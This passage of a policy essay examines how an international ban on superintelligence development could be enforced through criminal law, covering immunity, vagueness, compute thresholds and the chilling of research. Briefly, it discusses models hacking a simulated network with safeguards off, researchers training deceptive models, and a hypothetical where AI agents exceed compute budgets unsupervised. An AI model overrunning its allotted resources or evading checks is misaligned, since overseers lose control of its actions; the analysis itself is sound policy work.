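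The International Law Commission's draft articles set aside functional immunity for nine crimes (United Nations, 2025): genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade. Developing a weapon, even a biological one, is not on the list, and an oversized training run is even less like the crimes that are. In *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law professor Hua Deng recalls that the commission earlier left out offences such as terrorism and piracy, partly because it regarded most of them as "transnational" crimes and not crimes under international law in the strict sense. Prohibited AI development would almost certainly be classed as transnational too.

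Even the existing list is controversial. The International Law Commission (2026) provisionally adopted the article on exceptions on 28 April 2026. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, 2026) reports a vote of 23 to 4, with 3 abstentions. Members from India, Russia, Egypt, Nicaragua and China objected or urged caution. The Russian member counted only 8 of 54 national delegations that had called the article existing customary law, and 15 that had denied it. Fedorov and colleagues were that member's assistants, but Deng also finds too little state practice to support the exceptions. The commission adopted all 17 articles on 15 May. They are not a treaty, and Fedorov and colleagues expected the General Assembly to do little more than take note of them.

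Two French cases about Syria show how the rules work. On 25 July 2025 the Cour de cassation annulled a warrant for Bashar al-Assad over the chemical attacks near Damascus in 2013, because French judges had issued it while he was still president. The same day, the court refused functional immunity to Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank. According to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *French Court Rules*, French prosecutors accuse him of supporting the manufacture of chemical weapons.

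A prosecutor could not rely on the Mayaleh ruling to charge someone with helping a state carry out a banned AI training run that had no victims. According to FIDH (2025), a human-rights federation that took part in the case, Mayaleh was charged with complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity. Both are on the commission's list, and both concern attacks on people.

States can remove functional immunity among themselves by treaty. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, had no immunity from extradition to Spain for torture committed after all three countries had joined the Convention against Torture. That convention defines torture as something officials do or allow, so immunity for officials would have made it nearly meaningless. An AI treaty would need to remove immunity more explicitly, because its ban would also cover private companies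 and so would still have some effect if officials were immune. It could provide that no official may claim functional immunity before another party's courts for the treaty's crimes. China and Russia would probably resist such a clause, judging by the positions their commission members took, and the United States has a record of shielding its personnel from foreign trials.

Even without such a clause, a government that claims immunity for an official might have to accept responsibility for what the official did. *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (Fife, 2026) reports that the commission's drafting committee considered a rule to this effect, drawn from a 2008 judgment of the International Court of Justice. The committee thought the question too unsettled for a new rule and left it to the commentary. If the principle is right, a government whose AI scientist was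 arrested abroad would have to either let the scientist stand trial as a private offender or claim the work as its own and admit that it had broken the treaty.

In 1985, French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbor and killed a photographer. France denied involvement. New Zealand police arrested two of the agents, the French press investigated, and after about ten weeks the prime minister admitted that the agents had acted on orders. The two pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences, but France secured their transfer to a Pacific military base and brought both home within three years. The arrests still helped expose the state's role.

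The table shows how these rules would probably apply to a secret government AI program if the treaty contained no clause on immunity.

| Person | Prosecution in another state party |
|---|---|
| Head of government who ordered the run | Not while in office; afterwards, functional immunity probably covers the order |
| Director of a government laboratory | Functional immunity probably applies |
| Engineer at a private company under government contract | Possible, unless the work counts as exercising state functions |
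| Foreign trader who supplied the chips | Possible |

### What prosecutors could do about a state program

If a government cheats, prosecutors are most likely to reach the outsiders who help it. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, knowingly sold Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make chemical weapons in the 1980s. Iraq was never going to prosecute him, but Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes. A government running a banned training program would probably need foreign chips, and perhaps foreign cloud services or specialists. Each state party could prosecute its own citizens who supplied them, if its law covered assistance and conduct abroad.

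The threat of arrest abroad would matter more to AI researchers than it did to Soviet weapons scientists. A Soviet biologist in a closed institute in 1980 did not expect to visit the West, whereas leading AI researchers often have foreign degrees, and relatives and good job offers abroad. If the treaty removed their immunity, those who joined a banned state program would risk arrest in any state party they visited for the rest of their careers. Some would join anyway, but so few people can lead a frontier training run that a government might notice even a few refusals. A large country could train replacements, which limits how much the threat can achieve.

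Insiders have exposed state programs without help from criminal law. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. An insider in a banned AI program would need a safe way to report to someone outside their government. The whistleblowing scheme in ControlAI's draft sends reports to British law enforcement, so it may be of little use to someone reporting the British state.

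Making prohibited development a crime also lets a later government prosecute people for what they did under an earlier one, since most legal systems forbid punishing people under a law passed after the event. South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological weapons program in the 1980s, while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. After apartheid ended, the new state prosecuted the program's head, the cardiologist Wouter Basson, on charges that included murder and fraud. The judge threw out several charges because they concerned conspiracies to kill people abroad, and in 2002 acquitted Basson on the rest. Explicit jurisdiction over crimes abroad might have saved some of those charges. In Syria's case, French judges issued a new arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad after he lost power in December 2024, and it was still in force when a French court annulled an earlier warrant,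 according to JURIST's *France court overturns arrest warrant against former Syria president Bashar Al-Assad*, but he has asylum in Russia.

All of this takes much longer than a training run. Pasechnik defected some 15 years after Biopreparat began. To find a state-directed run while it was still going on, other governments would have to rely on chip inspections, satellite images, power records and their own spies. If they found one, their quickest remedies would be to cut off chip supplies, impose sanctions or suspend their own treaty obligations, none of which requires a criminal conviction.

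## Can the crime be defined clearly enough?

Criminal courts need much more precise wording than diplomats do, because the accused may lose years of freedom. Diplomats often keep a treaty's wording loose so that everyone will sign, and governments that disagree about what it forbids can negotiate. The bills and draft treaties define prohibited development by what a system can do, by the purpose or method of the work, or by training compute. Only the compute definition is clear enough today to justify imprisoning someone for training a model, and it covers only part of what supporters of a ban fear.

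### The rule against vague crimes

American courts strike down a criminal law as void for vagueness if ordinary people would have to guess what it forbids, or if it leaves that decision to police and prosecutors. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for public contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Workers doing the same job earned different rates, and it was unclear where the locality ended. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past convictions for crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its danger, and they reached different answers. The Court added that a standard such as "substantial risk" is usually acceptable when a jury applies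 it to what the accused actually did.

In Europe the rule comes from Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting people of anything that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that Article 7 also requires crimes to be clearly defined, though people may need a lawyer to understand the definitions. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), it upheld a supermarket manager's conviction for selling medicines unlawfully, although French courts had disagreed about which products counted as medicines. The court expected people in business to take special care, so a frontier AI company would find it harder than a student to complain that a law is vague. Governments cannot suspend Article 7 even in a national emergency, so the danger of superintelligence would not excuse a vague offence.

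Some well-known crimes are nonetheless vaguely defined. The Sherman Act of 1890 punishes contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", words that could describe almost any business deal, and the Supreme Court upheld it against a vagueness challenge in 1913. Prosecutors have mostly kept criminal charges for price-fixing, bid-rigging and similar schemes, and managers have learned from a century of judgments what those are. Courts also accept vague wording more readily when prosecutors must prove that the accused knew what they were doing. An AI offence would at first have no past judgments to clarify it, so whether it was clear enough would depend almost entirely on its wording and on the state of mind prosecutors had to prove.

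### A chemical weapons law and a jealous wife

American prosecutors have used a criminal law copied from a treaty against someone its negotiators never had in mind. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical on Amazon, and went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced Bond to six years in prison.

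Congress had copied the convention's definition almost word for word. Under that definition, any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm counts as a weapon unless the person has a peaceful purpose, and Bond had none. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices nevertheless voted to overturn the conviction. Six of them found no clear sign that Congress meant the law to cover a local assault, and they relied partly on what people ordinarily mean by "chemical weapon". They noted that the government's reading would make a federal criminal of a parent who thought of poisoning the goldfish with vinegar. Justice Scalia thought that the law plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no power to punish her. He complained that the majority had made a broad law unintelligible.

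The main issue in the case was federal power over local crime, which would matter much less for AI training. But American judges might treat a broad AI definition the same way. MIRI's draft agreement, published with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. The commentary says this may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. If Congress copied such a definition, the courts would probably narrow it, and nobody would know by how much until the appeals ended.

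Courts might narrow the definition further because of the crime's name. Suppose a statute bans "artificial superintelligence" and defines it as any system that matches people at many tasks. A judge who followed *Bond* could decide that "superintelligence" ordinarily means something far more powerful, and acquit a developer whom Congress meant to punish.

### Defining the crime by capability

Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September 2026 defined it as a system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to have them. In the bill as introduced, Stan reports, the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026),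 shortens this to a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

Under the September summary's wording, a prosecutor could make a serious case that today's best models are prohibited. As early as 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that AI models could solve hard exam questions and that some major technology companies said AI wrote a substantial share of their code. The defence could answer with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. Both sides would be right about the facts, so the jury would have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or a leading expert, and how to weigh success on hard exam questions against mistakes on easy ones.

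The change to "most domains or tasks" raises the threshold but does not make it clearer. Someone would have to list the domains before anyone could count a majority, and the result would depend on whether the list divided mathematics into twenty fields or manual skills into twenty trades.

The second half of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence in nearly the same way. This capability is closer to what people fear, but evaluators could not safely test for it directly, so a jury would have to infer it from a system's behavior in much smaller tests.

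The American bill's warning traits are even looser. According to Roll Call, they include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception trait would cover Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players in 2019 partly by bluffing, and any chatbot that plays a character in a game.

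Section 3 of ControlAI's May draft of the British bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities such as the police and the intelligence services. This avoids any comparison with human intelligence. But "circumvent" is a much weaker word than "neutralise", since criminals already circumvent the police every day.

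The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Expert witnesses would disagree about whether such a model "can" get past the intelligence services and do serious damage as a result. Section 5 of the draft requires that the system be able to exercise the precursor skills without meaningful human direction. Section 3 has no such requirement, so a model that could defeat the police only when used by a hostile state's hackers might also count.

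British law has one offence that depends on what a substance can do. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", with exemptions for alcohol, caffeine and medicines, among others. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. In 2017 trials collapsed over whether nitrous oxide was an exempt medicine, and the Court of Appeal settled the question later that year. The law survived, so defining a crime by capability, with a list of exceptions, may be workable. But a drug dealer sells a substance that already exists and has known effects, while an AI developer may not know what a system can do until it is built.

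Defining a crime by an AI system's capabilities works much better for an offence of releasing or operating the system than for an offence of training it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. A developer who cannot know beforehand whether a training run will produce a banned system has no fair warning, however carefully the drafters describe that system. This problem largely disappears once evaluators have tested the finished model and told its owner the results.

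### Defining the crime by purpose or method

Section 7 of the British draft appears to solve this by focusing on the accused's intent. It punishes anyone who intentionally engages in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. But it counts any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence.

One of those skills is the ability to independently obtain money or run a business that earns enough to buy services. A company that improves an AI agent for running online shops would be trying to develop that skill. Even if nobody there had thought about superintelligence, the company's harmless aims would be no defence to a charge that can bring a life sentence.

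An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase, on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Ministers may set numerical indicators, but these count only as evidence. A company could stay within every published figure and still be prosecuted, with experts disagreeing about whether the improvement was meaningful.

The same section punishes reckless disregard of the risk of developing a superintelligence. Section 8 defines this as failing to give "due consideration" to a substantial risk, or proceeding despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. English law once had a similar test. The House of Lords abandoned it for criminal damage in 2003, in the case of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who set fire to newspapers behind a shop. They had not realized that the building might burn, and the fire caused about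 £1 million of damage. Since then, prosecutors have generally had to prove that the accused was aware of the risk. The draft is fairer to defendants than the old rule, which took no account of the boys' age, but a court could still use it to convict an engineer who never saw the danger.

Under Section 8, the court must also presume a substantial risk whenever someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill or is materially connected with one. The section's presumption about people who ignore official precautions applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption about risk has no such qualification. A court might let the accused rebut it anyway. If it did not, the law would treat a company as having taken a substantial risk even if the company had shown that its improved shop agent was harmless.

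Section 14 defines prohibited development by method. It criminalizes intentionally pursuing automated AI research, defined as enabling AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development to a substantial extent. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the work, unless a person has specified or approved them before each material stage. Covered research includes choosing experiments, training and testing AI systems, and designing specialized chips.

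Leading laboratories already do much of this. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, but that may not satisfy section 14. The work is legal if a manager approves each experiment beforehand, but not if the manager instead reads the results at the end of the week and corrects the course, although most people would call both supervision.

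The offence has no minimum scale. Suppose a software company in Leeds lets its coding agents retrain its spam filter overnight and nobody approves the intermediate steps. As worded, the offence would treat this as automated AI research, with the same maximum sentence as building a superintelligence. A frontier laboratory could probably avoid the offence by having someone click "approve" at every stage. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but section 6, which defines material autonomy, has no such rule. The subsection containing that definition also cross-refers to itself, apparently by mistake, instead of to the definition of automated research.

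Defining the offence by method is still more promising than defining it by purpose. A company can decide whether to let AI systems set a research agenda, and it knows when it has done so. If the offence applied only above a certain amount of computing power and required real human review, a developer could comply. As drafted, the offence is broad enough to cover ordinary software work, yet the best-advised companies could easily avoid it.

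### Defining the crime by compute

MIRI's draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models. The threshold for the ban is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the American bill would pause work only at 10^25.

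Outside monitored sites, the draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs 989 trillion operations a second in standard 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, but also that the chips are busy half the time, so the average speed is still 989 trillion operations a second.

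16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A hobbyist with half a million dollars' worth of chips would thus have to run them nonstop for two years to commit the crime. The hobbyist could accidentally break the monitoring rule within about a week, which is a good reason not to punish a first failure to report with prison. A company with 100,000 H100s would cross the 10^24 line in under three hours, but it would have needed permission to start because it would pass 10^22 within two minutes.

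Permission also gives the developer a clear answer. Under Scher and colleagues' text, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. *Article IV* of the earlier web version, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the inspecting agency extends the period. Written approval is much safer than silence for an engineer who could go to prison for a run that wasn't approved.

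Drafters would still need rules for counting computation. MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches for better settings, but it leaves unclear when several runs on the same model count as one. A developer could train to 9 × 10^23 operations, stop, and continue with a series of smaller runs. The EU's AI Act deals with this by counting cumulative computation, including computation used to generate artificial training data. MIRI's draft would also ban a large weather model unless it received one of the exemptions for safe uses.

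Prosecutors would have to prove how much computation a model used from machine logs rather than outside estimates. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. California's law on frontier AI uses that figure to define a frontier model, so it seems not to cover most of those models.

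### How fast a fixed line becomes outdated

Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capabilities more to better algorithms than to extra computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, training that needed 10^24 operations when the treaty took effect would need fewer than 10^22 after about 2.6 years (ln(100) ÷ ln(6)). MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of threefold progress a year, which gives 4.2 years.

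| Years after the treaty starts | Compute for the same capability, sixfold progress | Time on 16 H100s | Compute for the same capability, threefold progress | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 20 days | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
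| 4 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 14 hours | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

By the third year at the faster rate, a small group could spend a long weekend training a model as capable as those the treaty had banned, legally and without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

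MIRI proposes restricting algorithm research as well, which should slow the compute limit's decay if it works. But that brings back the vague wording the limit was supposed to avoid. The draft restricts improvements that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically reduce the computation needed. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which only to monitor, and could revise the boundary. Researchers could ask it for a ruling, which is useful, but such rulings are a weak basis for a crime if the researcher did not know to ask.

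### Changing the line when prison depends on it

The other response is to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change them at once if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is a sensible rule for inspectors, but in a criminal law it could make a run that was legal one day punishable the next.

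National law already does something similar for drugs. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to temporarily ban a new drug without waiting for the usual procedure, which makes it a crime to produce or sell the drug. But the attorney general is an American official who publishes the order in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce decisions about a pesticide that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had made after the United States ratified it. The judges worried about letting an international body make American law. An American regulator would therefore probably have to adopt each new AI threshold before anyone in the United States could go to prison for crossing it. Other countries would need similar steps, which many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention were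 slow to take when its list of chemicals changed.

The British draft gives ministers even more influence over the crime. They would write the precautions that developers must take, and these rules would stand without a vote in Parliament unless one House objected. The Commons last struck down such a rule in 1979. Yet breaking these precautions would be enough to prove the recklessness that can lead to a life sentence, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

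When a threshold is lowered, the new limit should apply only to runs that begin after a published date. Developers working near the banned level would hear about the change easily, because inspectors would already be on site. The people most likely to break the new limit unknowingly are those below the monitoring threshold. If that threshold fell from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, someone with 16 H100s would reach it in 18 hours without ever having been visited by an inspector.

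A temporary threshold raises a further problem in Europe. In *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that if the law changes between the offence and the final judgment, the defendant is entitled to the more lenient version. A researcher who crossed an emergency threshold might escape conviction if it lapsed before the final judgment, unless the courts made an exception for temporary rules.

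### When AI agents run the experiments

Suppose a research manager gives a team of AI agents 2,000 H100s for a week and asks for a better training method. The agents launch thousands of experiments, which together pass 10^24 floating-point operations after just under six days. The agents chose every experiment, and nobody read the logs.

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot go to prison, but this hardly matters if the manager wanted the banned run. English law has long held that someone who gets an unwitting person, such as a child, to commit a crime is the offender. US federal law (18 U.S.C. 2) punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. The difficult case is a manager who asked only for a better method. No human knew that the agents would break the law, so a prosecution would fail if the offence required knowledge of the banned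 run.

A charge of recklessness might succeed, depending on what the manager knew about these agents. A jury could reasonably convict if the agents had exceeded their budgets before and the manager had seen the reports and left the limits off, but it probably should not if the agents had always kept to their budgets.

A compute limit makes the manager's responsibility easier to establish than a capability limit does. The company has a record of who assigned the chips. Whoever gave the agents 2,000 H100s for a week could have worked out with one multiplication that this was enough computing power to break the ban, but nobody could have calculated from the budget that the agents would produce a system able to subvert the intelligence services. When judging who directed an activity, a court applying the British draft may consider who allocated the staff, computing power and infrastructure.

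Section 14 avoids much of the difficulty by making it a crime to set up research in which AI systems act without prior human approval. The crime comes before any particular experiment, so it does not matter that nobody foresaw that experiment. This is the best feature of defining the crime by method, and it will become more useful as agents take over more of the work, including allocating chips to one another.

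### Who has to prove what

MIRI's draft presumes that anyone who trains above its limits without authorization is aiming to create superintelligence. Between governments, this presumption prevents a state from arguing that its huge model was only a chatbot. In an American criminal trial, the presumption would probably be unconstitutional. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the trial judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove intent.

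A similar objection applies to the British draft's defence for individuals, who must show that they could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with two kilograms of cocaine said that he had not known what was in his bag. He faced a possible life sentence, and most of the Law Lords thought that the accused in such a case should only have to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, which the prosecution would then have to disprove beyond reasonable doubt. British courts have allowed the full burden of proof to fall on the accused for lesser offences, such as being drunk in charge of a car.

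Courts have long expected people accused of acting without a licence to prove that they hold one. If the crime were training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP without a permit, the prosecution would have to prove how much computation was used and that the accused knew about it, and the accused could produce a permit if they had one. Neither side would need an expert on what the model could do.

### Which definition can carry a prison sentence

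The table applies the wording of each text to four invented cases.

| Case | Capability: the American bill's definition of superintelligence | Method: section 14 of the British draft | Compute: MIRI's 10^24 ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small company's agents retrain its spam filter overnight without approval | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A university trains a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Not covered | Not covered if people direct the research | Covered, unless exempt |
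| A company releases the strongest model of December 2026 | Arguable | Not covered | Not covered, since the ban concerns training |
| Three years from now, a laboratory uses 5 × 10^21 FLOP to match a model that once needed 10^24 | Arguable | Covered only if AI systems led the research | Not covered |

The compute ban gives the clearest answers, but it misses the last case, which may be the most dangerous. The capability definition addresses that case, but a jury would have to decide whether it applies. No wording can remove this trade-off while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

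A long prison sentence is defensible for knowingly training above a published compute limit without permission, if legislators keep the limit up to date. The American bill's pause at 10^25 operations is therefore the part most likely to survive a vagueness challenge. Research methods are a weaker basis for criminal penalties. A narrower version of section 14 could perhaps support a criminal penalty for large projects, but most restrictions on algorithm research are better suited to licences and fines.

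Criminal law can still take capability into account if an official first makes the difficult judgment about it. Under the British draft, the Home Secretary must state the grounds for an emergency order and the activities it covers, and the company can challenge the order in court. Anyone who receives an order knows exactly what to stop, and ignoring it without a reasonable excuse is a crime. Yet that offence carries at most two years in prison, while the much vaguer offences in sections 7 and 14 carry life.

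## Would such laws chill legitimate research or be enforced selectively?

A vague criminal law can lead researchers to give up lawful work because it looks too close to a crime, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Someone charged under such a law can ask a judge to narrow it, but a researcher choosing next year's project can more easily avoid the risk by working on something else. These decisions never reach a court, so we can't learn much about how common they are by counting prosecutions.

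Becker's comparison of gain and risk applies to honest people too. Suppose a doctoral student thinks a paper would be worth £20,000 to her career, and that a criminal investigation would cost her £500,000 in legal fees, lost work and damaged reputation, even if it ended without charges. She will drop the project if she thinks the chance of an investigation is above 4%, even if the real chance is far lower. The paper might also save the public millions by revealing a flaw, but she would receive almost none of that benefit.

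A large company has staff lawyers and more to gain from the same work, so it would continue at a level of legal risk that would stop a student. The student's university may also block her project, since an administrator who approves a risky project gains little if it succeeds. Cautious and poorly funded researchers would therefore leave first, which would shift AI research from universities and small nonprofits to the large companies that the treaty is meant to restrain.

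### The AI work most exposed

People who test models for dangerous abilities would be among the most exposed to prosecution. To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators turn off its safeguards, give it tools and sometimes train it further on hacking tasks, because an attacker could do the same. Hacking without human direction is one of the precursor skills in ControlAI's draft of the British bill, so an evaluator who trained a model to do it better could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence. Section 7 rules out the defence that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". The ban binds the Crown, so it would also cover testers at the government's AI Security Institute.

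This exclusion applies only to the intentional offence. A researcher accused of recklessness could still point to the purpose of the work, but section 8 requires the court to disregard any extra precautions designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence rather than to prevent one. The court might therefore give little weight to a secure container that a team had built for its test model.

Safety researchers also deliberately train small models to deceive people, to test whether their detection methods work. Deception is one of the American bill's warning traits, so a university laboratory that kept one of these models on a server could be breaking the law.

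Such laws might also discourage developers from releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter and which the developer cannot recall. The British draft has a rule on people "partly responsible" for an offence, so a developer might fear liability for what a stranger did with the model years later. Academics who study the inner workings of AI models depend heavily on these downloads. If a few companies stopped publishing weights, much of that research would end, even if no prosecutor ever threatened an academic.

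University laboratories have few chips and put much of their effort into getting more out of each one. MIRI's draft would restrict the most successful work of this kind. The British draft's ban on automated AI research also covers AI systems that devise evaluation methods or training data for other AI systems without prior human approval. The ban has no exception for safety research, even though a safety team may want AI agents to run thousands of tests overnight.

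### Pathogen research after 2001

The United States created new crimes for handling dangerous pathogens after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, the USA PATRIOT Act made it illegal to possess any biological agent for an inappropriate reason. It also barred "restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal records and citizens of certain countries, from possessing the listed pathogens and toxins known as select agents. A 2002 law required laboratories that held select agents to register.

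Prosecutors soon used the new powers. In 2002 they charged Tomas Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who had kept old vials of anthrax-infected cow tissue when he cleared out a freezer. He avoided a trial by agreeing to supervision and community service. In 2003 they charged Thomas Butler, a plague specialist in Texas who had reported 30 vials missing. A jury acquitted him of the main charges about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts, mostly about his contracts with drug companies, and he received two years in prison. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* described fear among prominent biologists.

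To test whether the research suffered, Dias and colleagues counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The review article *Pathogen Security* gives their figures for papers published per $1 million of research funding.

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
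| Anthrax (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the cost of a paper would otherwise have risen as it did for *Klebsiella*, it rose 3.7 times more than expected for anthrax and 1.5 times more for Ebola. But the number of papers on the regulated pathogens also rose, as did the number of researchers writing them. Congress had greatly increased spending on biological defence, and much of the new money may have gone to projects that produce few papers. *Pathogen Security* points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, so we cannot blame the rules alone for the higher cost.

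The pathogen laws therefore provide little evidence that criminal penalties drive scientists out of a field. They suggest that scientists will accept the rules if the government funds their work well and publishes a list of what it regulates. A government that made some AI research a crime and left safety researchers to find their own funding could not count on the same result.

### Security researchers and anti-hacking law

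Security researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software are a closer match for AI evaluators, because their methods resemble those of criminals. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act ban unauthorized access to computers without clearly exempting people who mean to help.

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 110 researchers who look for security flaws in other companies' products. Almost half (49%) had feared legal action over their work, and 53% of those, about a quarter of all respondents, had changed or dropped a project because of it. One had "sat on a vuln [vulnerability] for a decade". Companies had threatened 22% with legal action, but only two people had ever been defendants in court, fewer than a tenth of the number who had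 changed their plans. The survey went to 1,369 people, and those with a bad experience were probably more likely to reply, so the true shares may be lower.

The same team tested whether researchers can protect themselves by asking first. Four well-known specialists asked 75 companies for permission to test their products. In the 53 cases that produced usable results, academics received permission 13 times out of 33 and independent researchers 2 times out of 20. Most companies did not answer the independent researchers. Three other specialists had agreed to take part but withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies.

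Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withdrawn talks. Others kept the flaws they found secret, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three described offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the campaign group disclose.io. Park and Thomas chose people who had already had legal trouble, so their interviews show how researchers react but not how many do.

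AI evaluators could be in the same position. Someone who discovers that a published model has a banned ability might also possess the model illegally, and would need protection before reporting it.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that the legal worry interview participants mentioned most often was contract law, not criminal law, because testing a product can break its terms of service. Anti-hacking law came next. A treaty that relied on fines or lawsuits instead of criminal penalties would therefore still discourage some lawful research. Participants with experience of both companies and universities generally felt better protected in companies, so academics would probably be discouraged most.

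On 19 May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make products safer. Prosecutors must consult a specialist section before bringing any anti-hacking charge. If the section advises against the charge, they must inform the deputy attorney general, and in some cases get approval, before going ahead.

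The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called the US Department of Justice's updated charging policy a "good start" that did not "go far enough", according to The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022). The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers doubt improvements based on non-binding guidance will last. The statute itself should therefore define good-faith AI evaluation, so that a change of administration would not remove the definition.

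### The China Initiative

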